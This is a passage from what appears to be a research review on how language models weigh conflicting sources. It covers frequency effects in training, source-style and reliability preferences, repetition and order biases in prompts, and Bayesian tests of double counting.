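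A 3.5-million-parameter model then usually preferred the more common solution. When coherent errors made up 60 percent of the solutions, it preferred the false solution in 72 percent of pairs, and at 80 percent, in 90 percent of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong solution. A model that followed frequency perfectly would prefer the more common solution in every pair, so this model followed frequency only roughly.

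One coherent rule did not fit the pattern. It added the same number to the first product in each arithmetic problem and left the remaining steps correct. The correct share was 62.6 percent at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6 percent at 86 million. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

An earlier version of the paper explained the results by compression, arguing that training should favour the simpler, correct system because a complicated set of errors takes more information to store. Two experiments seemed to support this. When the training text used two false rules at random instead of one, pair accuracy rose from 47 to 79 percent, but the correct share barely changed, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. When a single false rule used a table of 64 numbers instead of one, the correct share fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent, although a comparison with only the error in the training text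 had shown a large rise. Krestnikov withdrew the claims that the preference for the truth grows with the complexity of the errors, that coherent errors beat the truth, and that the preference for correct solutions exists at every model size.

A newer experiment changes only how predictable the errors are. It always scores the correct answer against the same list of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers, but varies how the errors in the training text are chosen from that list. The easiest pattern to learn uses the last digit of one number in the problem to determine the error. Harder patterns use the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers.

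| How the training text picks the wrong answer | Correct share | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% | 418 million to 3.08 billion |
| From three digits | 47.6–48.8% | 418 and 474 million |
| From two digits | 48.6–49.2% | 418 and 474 million |
| From one digit | 43.1–44.7% | 418 million to 3.08 billion |

Frequency matching predicts between 50 and 51.3 percent in every row, so it cannot explain the differences. Correct answers had an advantage over errors that the model could not predict from the problem, but lost it when the errors followed a pattern. However, even in the one-digit case, the correct answer had 64 to 72 percent of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that fits the pattern. The low correct share could also mean the models were less sure of the mathematics, since the one-digit and random versions used different problems.

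### Whether the source matters

All these experiments compare claims without telling the model anything about who made them. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a document's style affects how much weight the model gives it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, now an old model, on two contradictory sets of facts about each of 1,000 fictional people. For each person, five biographies in one style contained one set of facts, and five in a different style contained the other. Their preference score is the percentage of test statements for which the model gives the first style's version a higher probability. The score would be close to 50 if only frequency mattered.

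| Comparison | Preference for the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspapers or novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports or novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers or social media | 60.7% |
| Correct or poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspapers or scientific reports | 50.3% |
| Social media or novels | 50.2% |

In the Pythia family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3 percent at 6.9 billion parameters. A linear pool could produce this preference if the test statements resembled newspaper text, because the newspaper sources would then get more weight. But when Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the preference for newspapers over novels was still 64.8 percent.

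They suspected that models favour styles that usually agree with the rest of their training data. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some people, additional biographies in a neutral style supported one group's version more often than the other's, in ratios of up to nine to one. For the rest, each group had one biography per person, with no additional support. Models also favoured the better-supported group's version for this second set of people. With equal support, the preference score stayed near 50 percent. Additional biographies also changed an existing preference for newspapers over novels. Equal support removed it, and nine-to-one support for the novels reversed it.

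These results violate anonymity, because swapping the two groups' claims about a person changes which version the model prefers. They also violate independence, because the answer about one person depends on what the sources claimed about other people. A source gains weight here by agreeing with other documents, whether or not they are right. If most documents repeat a myth, sources that repeat it could gain weight on unrelated questions.

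Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, looked for a similar effect in what a model learns from new text. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on aliases for famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings that served as a source name. In the first stage, the training text also included questions and answers that confirmed every definition from one source and contradicted every definition from the other. The second stage contained only new definitions, with no evidence about which were correct.

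The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions came from the source that had been reliable in the first stage. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs, and it disappeared when the source's name no longer predicted whether its definitions were correct. When the name predicted correctness 95 percent of the time, the model learned false definitions from the usually reliable source better than true ones from the other. The effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and grew with model size. However, no alias had competing definitions in the second stage, so the experiment shows unequal learning rather than how a model resolves a direct conflict. On some questions, the model also did better with definitions from a completely new source than with those from the reliable one, which is puzzling.

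The source's name probably has to come before the claim. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect only when the famous person's name was the last part of the definition. When Li and colleagues moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups. This makes sense for next-token prediction, since a source's name cannot help predict a claim that comes before it.

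Ordinary pretraining does little to link facts to particular documents. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) added an identifier to every training document and then taught a model to cite these identifiers. The model could often cite the right document even for facts that were not used in the citation training. But each fact appeared in only one document, so the experiment did not test how the model would weigh conflicting sources.

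### When repetition counts against a claim

Repetition can also lower the probability a model assigns to a claim if repeated claims in its training data tend to be outdated. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained models with 26 million parameters on documents in an artificial language, where later statements update earlier ones. For example, a document might state five times that Anna's city is Rome and later state once that it is Oslo. The correct answer is the latest value, Oslo, which is also always the least mentioned. A model could therefore answer every question correctly by choosing either the latest value or the rarest.

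To separate these rules, Liao and Liang changed all but the first "Rome" to "Oslo". Oslo was still the latest value and now had five mentions instead of one. If the models counted mentions as votes, this change should have made Oslo more probable relative to Rome. With five or more repetitions, it usually did the opposite:

| Mentions of the old value | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
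| Documents in which extra mentions hurt the correct answer | 48% | 77% | 86% | 96% | 88% |

This rules out simple vote counting as a general description of these models, but it is compatible with the frequency-matching prediction, which depends on how often each answer follows a given kind of document in training. In this language, a value with many mentions was never the answer, so training would push the models to avoid it.

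The experiment also shows that training data can fail to determine a rule. Liao and Liang trained 75 models, three for each of 25 settings, and each answered at least 99.9 percent of ordinary questions correctly. But in one setting with three repetitions, extra mentions hurt the correct answer in 10, 48 and 98 percent of documents for the three models, which differed only in their random starting conditions. Choosing the latest value and choosing the rarest gave the same answers throughout training, so the training objective did not favour either. An as-if rule inferred from one model may therefore not apply to another trained on the same data.

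The timing was much more consistent. The models first learned to copy whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document. They stopped doing this before step 1,000 of training when the old value appeared 16 times, but only around step 6,000 when it appeared three times.

### Where the network keeps conflicting facts

*Where Knowledge Collides* also looked inside the models after they had learned the contradictory biographies. As GPT-2 XL processed a question through its 48 layers, its uncertainty about the answer at first fell just as it did in a comparison model trained without contradictions. From about layer 40, uncertainty kept falling in the comparison model but rose in the model that had learned two conflicting facts. The other three models showed a similar pattern.

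The researchers could often switch a model's answer to the fact it had not chosen by finding the 30 attention heads that contributed most to that fact and multiplying their output by five. This changed the answer in 84 to 99 percent of cases for fictional people, but only in 48 to 78 percent for real people and events. Real facts may be harder to separate because the models had already read uncontrolled mentions of both versions during pretraining.

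They also searched for heads that took part in at least half of all conflicts, which might form a general mechanism for settling them. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from the comparison model changed 5 to 52 percent of answers about fictional people and 3 to 29 percent about real entities. These results suggest that a model stores competing facts separately and the question determines which signal is stronger. The results do not show whether the signals combine as a linear pool.

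Separate storage could also make it harder to combine facts from different sources. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on claims from experts who made no mistakes, then asked questions that needed one fact from each of two experts. The model had learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34 percent of these questions correctly, while simple guessing strategies reached about 20 percent. Its accuracy rose above 60 percent when it wrote out the intermediate fact first. A model can therefore learn claims from many sources without inferring what they imply together.

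### From small models to large ones

Frequency weighting is the property most likely to carry over to large models, because it follows from the pretraining objective and appeared in experiments with different kinds of text and models. It is only approximate, since models give errors they can't predict less weight than their frequency suggests. Krestnikov found the resulting advantage for correct answers in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, but it was barely visible in a 413-million-parameter model with an older design, so architecture may matter as well as size.

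Anonymity is less likely to hold in large models than in small ones, because the effects of style and source reliability both grew with model size. Real training text also contains many more clues about its source than a random string does. However, the experiments on style and reliability trained already pretrained models on a small amount of artificial text, so they don't show how strong such preferences become when a model is trained on reliable and unreliable sources together from the start.

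The evidence on coherent errors is the hardest to generalize, because a false rule in an isolated set of mathematical problems contradicts little else in the training text, whereas a false theory of medicine conflicts with chemistry, hospital records and much more. Krestnikov imitated such conflicts by adding steps that checked the results of false rules against other kinds of problem. Pair accuracy rose from 47 to 71 percent at 3.5 million parameters and from 51 to 61 percent at 86 million. Large models may therefore resist coherent falsehoods better when those falsehoods contradict their other knowledge, but Krestnikov did not measure the correct share for this experiment.

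## Experiments with conflicting documents in the prompt

Researchers can add, copy or reorder documents in a prompt without training a new model, so these experiments take less compute than training experiments and can test more variations. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B five, ten or twenty documents per question and varied how many supported each answer. At most two supported the correct answer and at most two supported a false answer that ChatGPT had invented, in ratios of 2:0, 2:1, 2:2, 1:2 and 0:2. The model leaned towards the answer with more documents, and Jin and colleagues concluded that such systems follow majority rule.

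The test does not establish that the model follows majority rule, because a model that matches frequencies would also lean towards the more frequent answer. Under majority rule, the model should always answer correctly when truthful documents outnumber misleading ones 2:1 and never when the ratio is 1:2, whereas under frequency matching it should answer correctly two-thirds and one-third of the time. The test also cannot separate the effect of more sources from that of more passages containing the same answer, because each extra document adds both. Equal numbers of truthful and misleading documents did not produce an even split in a related test, where the answers of five of the eight models shared more words with the misleading documents.

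### A ranking of sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the number of sources from the amount of text. They made 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables about 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities by changing one detail at a time. For example, two tables might give different nationalities for the same person. Thirteen open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters then answered multiple-choice questions about these details.

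Each model saw the tables first without sources and then with an invented source for each: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media account. The *source preference* is the resulting change in the probability of answer A:

SP = P(A | both sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 55 percent without sources, and 70 percent when a government agency supports A and a social media account supports B. Its preference for the government agency is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55 percent removes any preference for the wording of A, and averaging over both orders of the tables balances out position effects.

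All 13 models favoured tables with a source over tables without one. Overall, they ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals, with no clear order between named people and social media accounts. Their rankings of these four source types contained no cycles, and 11 models put both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

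The ranking violates anonymity, because the answer can change if a government agency and a social media account swap claims. That may be sensible, since a civil registry is usually more reliable on a person's date of birth than a stranger online. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found a similar effect with real news outlets. Models chose one of three articles on the same event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Showing the outlets' names substantially changed the choices. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, though smaller models had weaker preferences.

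Asking a model which source is more credible does not reliably reveal how it ranks sources. Schuster and colleagues put this question to models for 195 combinations of model and source contrast. In 139 combinations, the stated preference favoured the same source as the model's behaviour, but more strongly. In 38, it favoured the other source.

When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it less than 3 percent probability on average, even when no sources were named and nothing favoured either table. Some larger models gave it much more, up to 59 percent for Qwen2.5 32B. Eleven models still ranked the source types in the same order.

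### Two sources or two copies

Schuster and colleagues then compared a government agency with social media accounts as conflicting sources, varying the number of accounts and the number of tables separately. The results table gives the average change in source preference compared with one account and one table.

| Support for the social media claim | Accounts | Tables | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
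| One account, table repeated | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
| Two accounts named on one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| Two accounts, each with its own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |

When two tables carried the social media claim, all the models favoured it over the government's, whether the tables came from one account or two. When a single table named both accounts, the models still preferred the government's claim. A second copy of the text changed the preference by about 28 to 30 points, and a second account changed it by about 4 to 6. These differences are approximate because the averages ignore the direction of each model's change.

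Majority rule counts sources, so it predicts the same result in both cases with two accounts and no change when one account's table is repeated. The models instead behaved more as if they counted tables. Counting tables violates irrelevance of syntax, the merging postulate IC3, because stating a claim twice is logically equivalent to stating it once. Bayes' rule would also give no extra weight to an exact copy of a report.

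The right weight for the second account is less clear, because two accounts that post identical tables may have copied each other. A careful reader might therefore also discount the second one. But a reader who suspected copying would have no reason to trust one account more for posting its table twice.

Repetition can also change a model's answer when no source is named. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, saw six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and then answered again. The table shows how often models abandoned a correct answer.

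| Text between the two answers | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines for an option that does not exist | 15.2% |
| Six lines from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six paraphrased lines without a speaker | 65.9% |
| Six identical lines without a speaker | 66.5% |
| Six lines from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

On average, six people influenced the models less than six unattributed lines did. If the models were counting votes, the people should have had more influence. Expert status added influence, but only about 13 points. When Hu and Qu put the same claim inside a corrupted log file, which hardly resembles a correction by the user, models still abandoned 67.7 percent of their correct answers. This suggests that unattributed lines influence models not only because they can pass for user corrections.

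### Reducing repetition bias

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources' credibility and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the bias but in most cases did not restore the original ranking.

They had more success with fine-tuning, which they tested on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. A smaller part of the loss kept the copy close to the original on prompts without repetition. The training data covered only 12 entities, and its sources were all newspapers or named people. They tested the copy on the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media accounts as sources and a prompt that told the model to consider credibility.

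| | Effect of repetition, before → after | Preference for government, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Government or no source | 45.9 → 9.6 points | 29.6 → 21.5 points |
| Government or social media | 33.2 → 7.2 points | 3.4 → 9.1 points |

The corrective training removed nearly four-fifths of the repetition bias in both comparisons, but it also reduced the model's preference for government information over unattributed information by about a quarter. Naming two accounts on one table had barely influenced the original models. After training, the model treated two accounts with separate tables more like two accounts named on one table. It might therefore give little weight to a second source that independently reports the same facts.

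Removing duplicates before the model reads them would be simpler, and Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that this would work for their identical tables. Copies in real collections are harder to recognise because publishers reword them, and deleting matching text regardless of its source can remove genuine corroboration.

### How much of the agreement comes from memory

Models can draw on memory when the questions are real, unlike in the experiments with fictional tables. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) introduces GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Google searches supplied 15,058 documents, about nine per question, with nearly equal numbers supporting yes and no across the dataset. The models saw one paragraph from each document, without its source or date. After reading all the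 paragraphs for a question, the four main models agreed with the majority of the documents 68 to 73 percent of the time.

Much of this agreement must have existed before the models read the documents, because the documents changed only 10 to 22 percent of their answers. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, agreed with the majority on 69 percent of questions after changing 12.1 percent of its answers. If every change was towards the majority, it had already agreed on about 57 percent of questions and disagreed on 43 percent. It therefore switched to the majority's answer on about 28 percent (12.1/43.1) of the questions where it had disagreed. If some changes went the other way, this share is lower. The last two columns show the same calculation for all four models.

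| Model | Agreement after reading | Answers changed | Agreement before reading, at least | Opposed answers that switched, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 73% | 17.1% | 56% | 39% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 68% | 21.5% | 47% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69% | 12.1% | 57% | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% | 10.4% | 60% | 26% |

If the models had followed majority rule, they would have switched every answer that most of the documents opposed. These bounds assume that both of Naphade's measures refer to the same yes-or-no answers. The models' answers would be expected to agree with the documents to some extent even before reading, because both the training data and the documents came from the web. An answer that matches the majority may therefore reflect what the model learned in training rather than how it combined the documents.

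Documents influenced the models more when Naphade supplied only those that opposed the models' initial answer. *Distinct* evidence means different documents, and *paraphrased* evidence means another model's rewordings of a single document. The flip threshold is the average number of documents needed to change an answer, counting only answers that changed.

| Model | Answers changed, distinct | Answers changed, paraphrased | Threshold, distinct | Threshold, paraphrased |
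|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

The models kept their initial answer in about a third of cases even when shown distinct documents that all opposed it. Paraphrases changed more answers but required more documents. On Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents changed more answers when the prompt had only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as more were added. Part of the paraphrases' advantage may come from their supply, because GroupQA has fewer than five documents per side on average, while a model can always write more paraphrases.

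Repetition mattered less when the models first saw one document on each side. In this setup, the models needed more evidence to change their answers. For Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents kept more of their influence than paraphrases did, but paraphrases still influenced smaller models more in some conditions. Tests with evidence on only one side may therefore overstate how much repetition matters when documents disagree.

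Some of Naphade's figures on the size of these shifts are inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 70B, the text reports that the documents raised the average probability of "yes" by 0.074, but the results table shows a rise of 0.007, from 0.681 to 0.688. Naphade also reports that the model's *plasticity*, the average absolute change in this probability, was 0.0074, although 12.1 percent of its answers changed. With a plasticity that low, the probabilities behind the changed answers could have moved by only 0.06 on average, even if all the others stayed the same.

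The reported plasticity is very close to the difference between the two averages, where shifts towards yes cancel out shifts towards no. A curve that Naphade fitted to ten models predicts a plasticity of about 0.12 at 70 billion parameters, sixteen times the reported value. The share of changed answers therefore better supports the paper's claim that larger models resist evidence more, though the differences are modest and come from only four models.

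Models also cannot reliably identify the documents that influenced them. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its decision most if removed, then removed each one in turn to check. The model named the right document on only 26 percent of 200 questions.

### The order of the documents

Naphade also tested anonymity by swapping the positions of two opposing documents and found that models were more likely to keep their initial answer when the document supporting it came first. For Llama 3.1 70B, the difference was only 3.5 percent.

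The effect is larger in summaries. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* estimates each document's contribution to a summary by removing documents in different combinations and measuring how much less probable the summary becomes according to a separate small model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first document's share was well above an equal share in all three types of conflict:

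| Type of conflict | First document's share | Approximate equal share |
|---|---|---|
| Different entities with the same name | 69.0% | 34% |
| Different levels of detail | 38.4% | 19% |
| Different perspectives | 35.0% | 22% |

Shuffling the documents did not remove the dominance of the first position, so the content of particular documents cannot explain it. The bias also appeared in the model's internal activations, which for all the documents together were shifted from the average of the activations for each document alone towards those for the first document. Adding a fixed correction towards this average made Llama 3.1 8B's summaries more balanced for all three types of conflict. In a second model, it slightly worsened the balance for different levels of detail. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which the developers of closed models do not provide.

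The strength of order effects depends on the model and the task. Khatri and Kapoor (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, tested how 11 models classify the reason for a disagreement, such as outdated information or a false source. Sensitivity to source order varied widely. The documents' dates had no measurable effect, although dates should help identify outdated information.

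### Memory, user and document

In ordinary use, a user may also state an opinion that conflicts with both the documents and the model's memory. Li, Chu and colleagues studied such conflicts in 27 models in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026). The models answered multiple-choice questions on common sense and mathematics. Each prompt could include a statement from a user, a statement from a document, both or neither, and each statement could be correct or incorrect. The researchers estimated how much each source changed the odds of a correct answer.

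For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, a correct document multiplied the odds by about 11 and a correct statement from the user by about 8. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of 54 combinations of model and dataset. The preference for documents was usually mild and depended on wording. When Li and colleagues replaced short generic statements with ones written for each question, documents and users had nearly equal influence.

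Post-training increased the influence of documents relative to users. In the Llama family, the average ratio of user to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85, so the models went from favoring users to favoring documents. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 0.95 to 0.84. The Qwen3 models favored documents more strongly when they reasoned before answering (a ratio of 0.80) than when they did not (0.89).

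For GPT-4o, knowing the answer multiplied the odds by about 70, the largest of the three estimated effects. This overstates memory's relative influence, because it compares correct memory with incorrect memory, while the other two estimates compare a correct statement with no statement. The statistical model also assumes that the sources' effects on the log odds add up, as they do when geometric pooling combines two-option judgments, so its results are not evidence that language models pool geometrically.

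The weight that models give to memory also varies from question to question. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures how well models resist wrong answers from other AI agents and how open they are to correct ones. It uses MMLU, a set of exam questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answers a model can rarely check by reasoning. Resistance was 74.9 percent on MMLU and 17.8 percent on SimpleQA, while openness to correct answers was 59.6 percent on MMLU and 94.3 percent on SimpleQA. A single set of weights for memory and other sources therefore cannot describe a model's behaviour on both tests.

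Relying more on memory does not always make a model more accurate. Jin and colleagues gave ChatGPT three documents that contradicted its initial answer. On one dataset, it stuck to its memory 18 percent of the time when that memory was correct and 51 percent of the time when it was wrong. The comparison may be unfair to the model because ChatGPT wrote the false documents itself, which may have made it more likely to follow them.

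Training a model to resist false information can also make it more likely to reject correct information. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on many combinations of correct and incorrect statements. Afterward, the model kept a correct answer against a wrong statement 67 percent of the time, up from 18 percent, but it accepted valid corrections 65 percent of the time, down from 92 percent.

*ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off between handling conflicts among documents and handling conflicts between documents and memory. The paper trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters using GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same question. Compared with training on both types of conflict together, training on one and then the other gave slightly better results on the second type but worse results on the first. The ReCon method gives the model extra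 attempts at whichever type currently has the weaker training signal. Compared with ordinary training on both types, this raised the score for conflicts among documents from 68.7 to 75.1 and for conflicts with memory from 54.6 to 63.5. The trade-off is therefore partly a result of the training method. The paper tested ReCon only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Frontier and reasoning models

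Newer models still weight sources unequally, and one source can outweigh several others. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on workplace discussions in which four sources estimated the same number. In one version, three sources put a company's customer retention at 80, 82 and 85 percent, and an analyst put it at 49 percent. The *source preference index* is 0 if the model's estimate equals the average of the other three sources' estimates and 1 if it equals the analyst's. Equal-weight linear pooling would give an estimate of 74 percent and an index of 0.25, while the median would give 81 percent and 0.04.

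When the analyst gave only a number, the models largely ignored it, much as the median would. When the analyst also described a plausible method and gave statistics, most models moved more than halfway to the analyst's number. The table shows averages over three subjects, for statistics that were either valid or impossible:

| Model | Index, valid statistics | Index, impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
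| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The analyst's weight depends on the message, so neither majority rule nor averaging with fixed weights fits these results. Giving more weight to an analyst who explains a sound method is reasonable, but the impossible statistics should have reduced that weight. In the retention example, the analyst claimed a margin of error of only 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 accounts. Every model identified this mistake in at least 95 percent of cases when it reviewed the claim alone. In the group discussion, the five models with visible reasoning questioned the claim in only 12 to 29 percent of runs, and they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of those runs.

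Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompts asking for statistical checks make models more sceptical in general but don't improve their judgment. Their results are more encouraging for some models. Asking Opus 4.5 to check whether the statistics were consistent reduced its index by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by only 0.05 for valid ones. The same prompt reduced Sonnet 4.5's index by about the same amount in both cases, which fits their conclusion better.

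Models can also treat a distrusted source's support for a claim as evidence against that claim. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) includes a preliminary test of six frontier models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on messages from Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly lie. An accusation from a trusted player made the models more suspicious of the accused, and one from a distrusted player made them less suspicious. This reversal is sensible when the accuser is probably lying, but linear pooling with non-negative weights cannot produce it.

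Other violations of anonymity are harder to defend. In the simulations in *RAG Collapse* (2026), every model tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, disproportionately cited documents it had written. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* found that the bias towards earlier documents also persists in GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It scores models from 0 (all documents contribute equally to a summary) to 100 (only one contributes). These three models scored between 20 and 34, depending on the type of conflict, compared with 34 to 42 for Llama 3.1 8B.

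Whether repetition bias persists is less certain. Schuster and colleagues tested no model above 72 billion parameters and did not let the models reason before answering, and Hu and Qu tested none above 9 billion. Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning barely changed the probabilities, but the prompt asked for it only after the model had given its first answer. A model that reasons first might notice that two documents are copies. Greater size alone may not remove the bias, since the larger Qwen2.5 models in Hu and Qu's tests were more susceptible.

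## Experiments in which the correct weighing is known

In the prompt experiments, copies, source labels and document order all shifted models' answers, but nobody knew exactly how large each shift should have been. If researchers invent the sources and set how often each one is right, they can use probability theory to calculate the correct answer and measure how far a model departs from it.

### What Bayes' rule requires

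Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A report from a source that is right 65 percent of the time multiplies the odds of its claim by 65/35, or about 1.86. If the sources' errors are independent, each further report multiplies the odds again, so the logarithms of these factors add. Starting from even odds, three agreeing reports give odds of about 6.4 to 1, or a probability of 86 percent. Two reports for the claim and one against it give 65 percent, because the report against the claim cancels one of the reports for it.

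If three sources each put the probability at 65 percent, linear and geometric pooling both return 65 percent, because their weights sum to one. Under Bayes' rule, by contrast, agreement between independent sources raises confidence above that of any single source.

Bayes' rule gives more weight to sources that are right more often. A source that is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9. Two sources that are each right 60 percent of the time multiply the odds of theirs by 1.5 each, or 2.25 together, so the first source outweighs them. On a yes-or-no question with even starting odds, Bayes' rule amounts to a weighted majority vote, and it matches an ordinary majority vote if all the sources are equally reliable.

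Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), the majority's accuracy approaches 100 percent as the number of sources grows, provided the sources are good and their errors are statistically independent. If each source is right 65 percent of the time, the majority among three such sources is right about 72 percent of the time, and the majority among eleven is right about 85 percent of the time.

Shared errors reduce this gain. Suppose three reporters read the same document, which is right 75 percent of the time, and each of them misreads it 20 percent of the time. Each reporter is still right 65 percent of the time, but a majority of the three is right only about 70 percent of the time. Adding reporters cannot raise this above 75 percent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) traces this limit on the jury theorem to a 2004 paper by Dietrich and List.

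For numerical estimates, a formula gives the size of the loss. Suppose k reports have normally distributed errors with the same variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of the reports has variance v[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, while the average of m independent reports has variance v/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With a correlation ρ of 0.3, three reports are worth 1.9 independent ones and ten are worth 2.7. Adding more reports never raises the total above 1/ρ, or about 3.3 independent reports.

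A reader has to know where reports came from to weigh them correctly. Bara considers two identical reports, each right 70 percent of the time. The correct probability is still 70 percent if the second report is a copy, but 84.5 percent if it is independent. A rule that uses only the two texts must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them. An experiment with a known correct answer therefore has to give the model information about how the reports depend on one another.

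### Three reports from one source

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) uses 2,976 cases in which the correct weighing is known. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, and each source issues three reports, each of which is right 65 percent of the time. *Dependence* is the correlation between the correctness of two reports from the same source. At 0 their errors are unrelated, and at 1 all three reports are the same. The prompt states the starting probability, the reliability, the dependence and how the reports are generated, which is enough to work out the correct answer.

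The table shows the number of independent reports that three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to. The third column gives the corresponding probability, assuming even odds at the start and ignoring the other source.

| Dependence | Correct weight | Correct probability | Weight by the formula for numerical estimates | Weight given by Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% | 3.00 | 3.91 |
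| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% | 1.88 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% | 1.36 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 65% | 1.00 | 2.91 |

Without any advice, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a probability within 0.001 of the correct one in all but two of the 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all but one. When Shao and colleagues replaced one report with a copy or a paraphrase of another, both models gave the replacement no extra weight. When the replacement was a new report from the same source, both changed their probabilities by exactly the right amount.

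Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence. At full dependence, the two extra reports add nothing, but Haiku counted the three as almost three independent reports. Starting from even odds, this gives a probability of about 86 percent instead of 65. Two open-weight models also overweighted fully dependent reports. Qwen2.5 32B counted three of them as 3.4 independent reports, and Gemma 3 27B counted them as 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave agreeing reports too little weight. More than half of its answers repeated the starting probability from the prompt, and at the two middle levels of dependence it gave three agreeing reports less weight than one report deserves.

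The two accurate models reasoned before they answered, while Shao and colleagues ran Haiku and Luna with reasoning switched off. The results therefore don't show whether the accurate models did better because they were stronger or because they had a chance to calculate. A follow-up suggests that calculation matters. Haiku could still write out some working before its answer, and with a new prompt that prohibited this, its exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998. Because the follow-up took place after the main run, part of the drop could have another cause.

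### When counting each source once helps

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only each source's earliest report, treat it as right 65 percent of the time and ignore the others. This is correct when a source's later reports are copies of its first, but otherwise it discards evidence. Suppose all six reports from two sources agree, their errors are independent, and both answers start out equally likely. The correct probability is then 98 percent, but a model that follows the instruction uses only two reports and gets 78 percent.

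Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, so their error rose from almost zero to the full error of the rule. The next table shows the average squared distance from the correct probability, where 0 is perfect.

| Dependence | Rule followed exactly | Haiku unaided | Haiku with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
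| 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Haiku also followed the instruction closely, which made its answers worse when dependence was low and better when it was high, because the rule was nearly right in the cases where Haiku's own double counting hurt its answers most.

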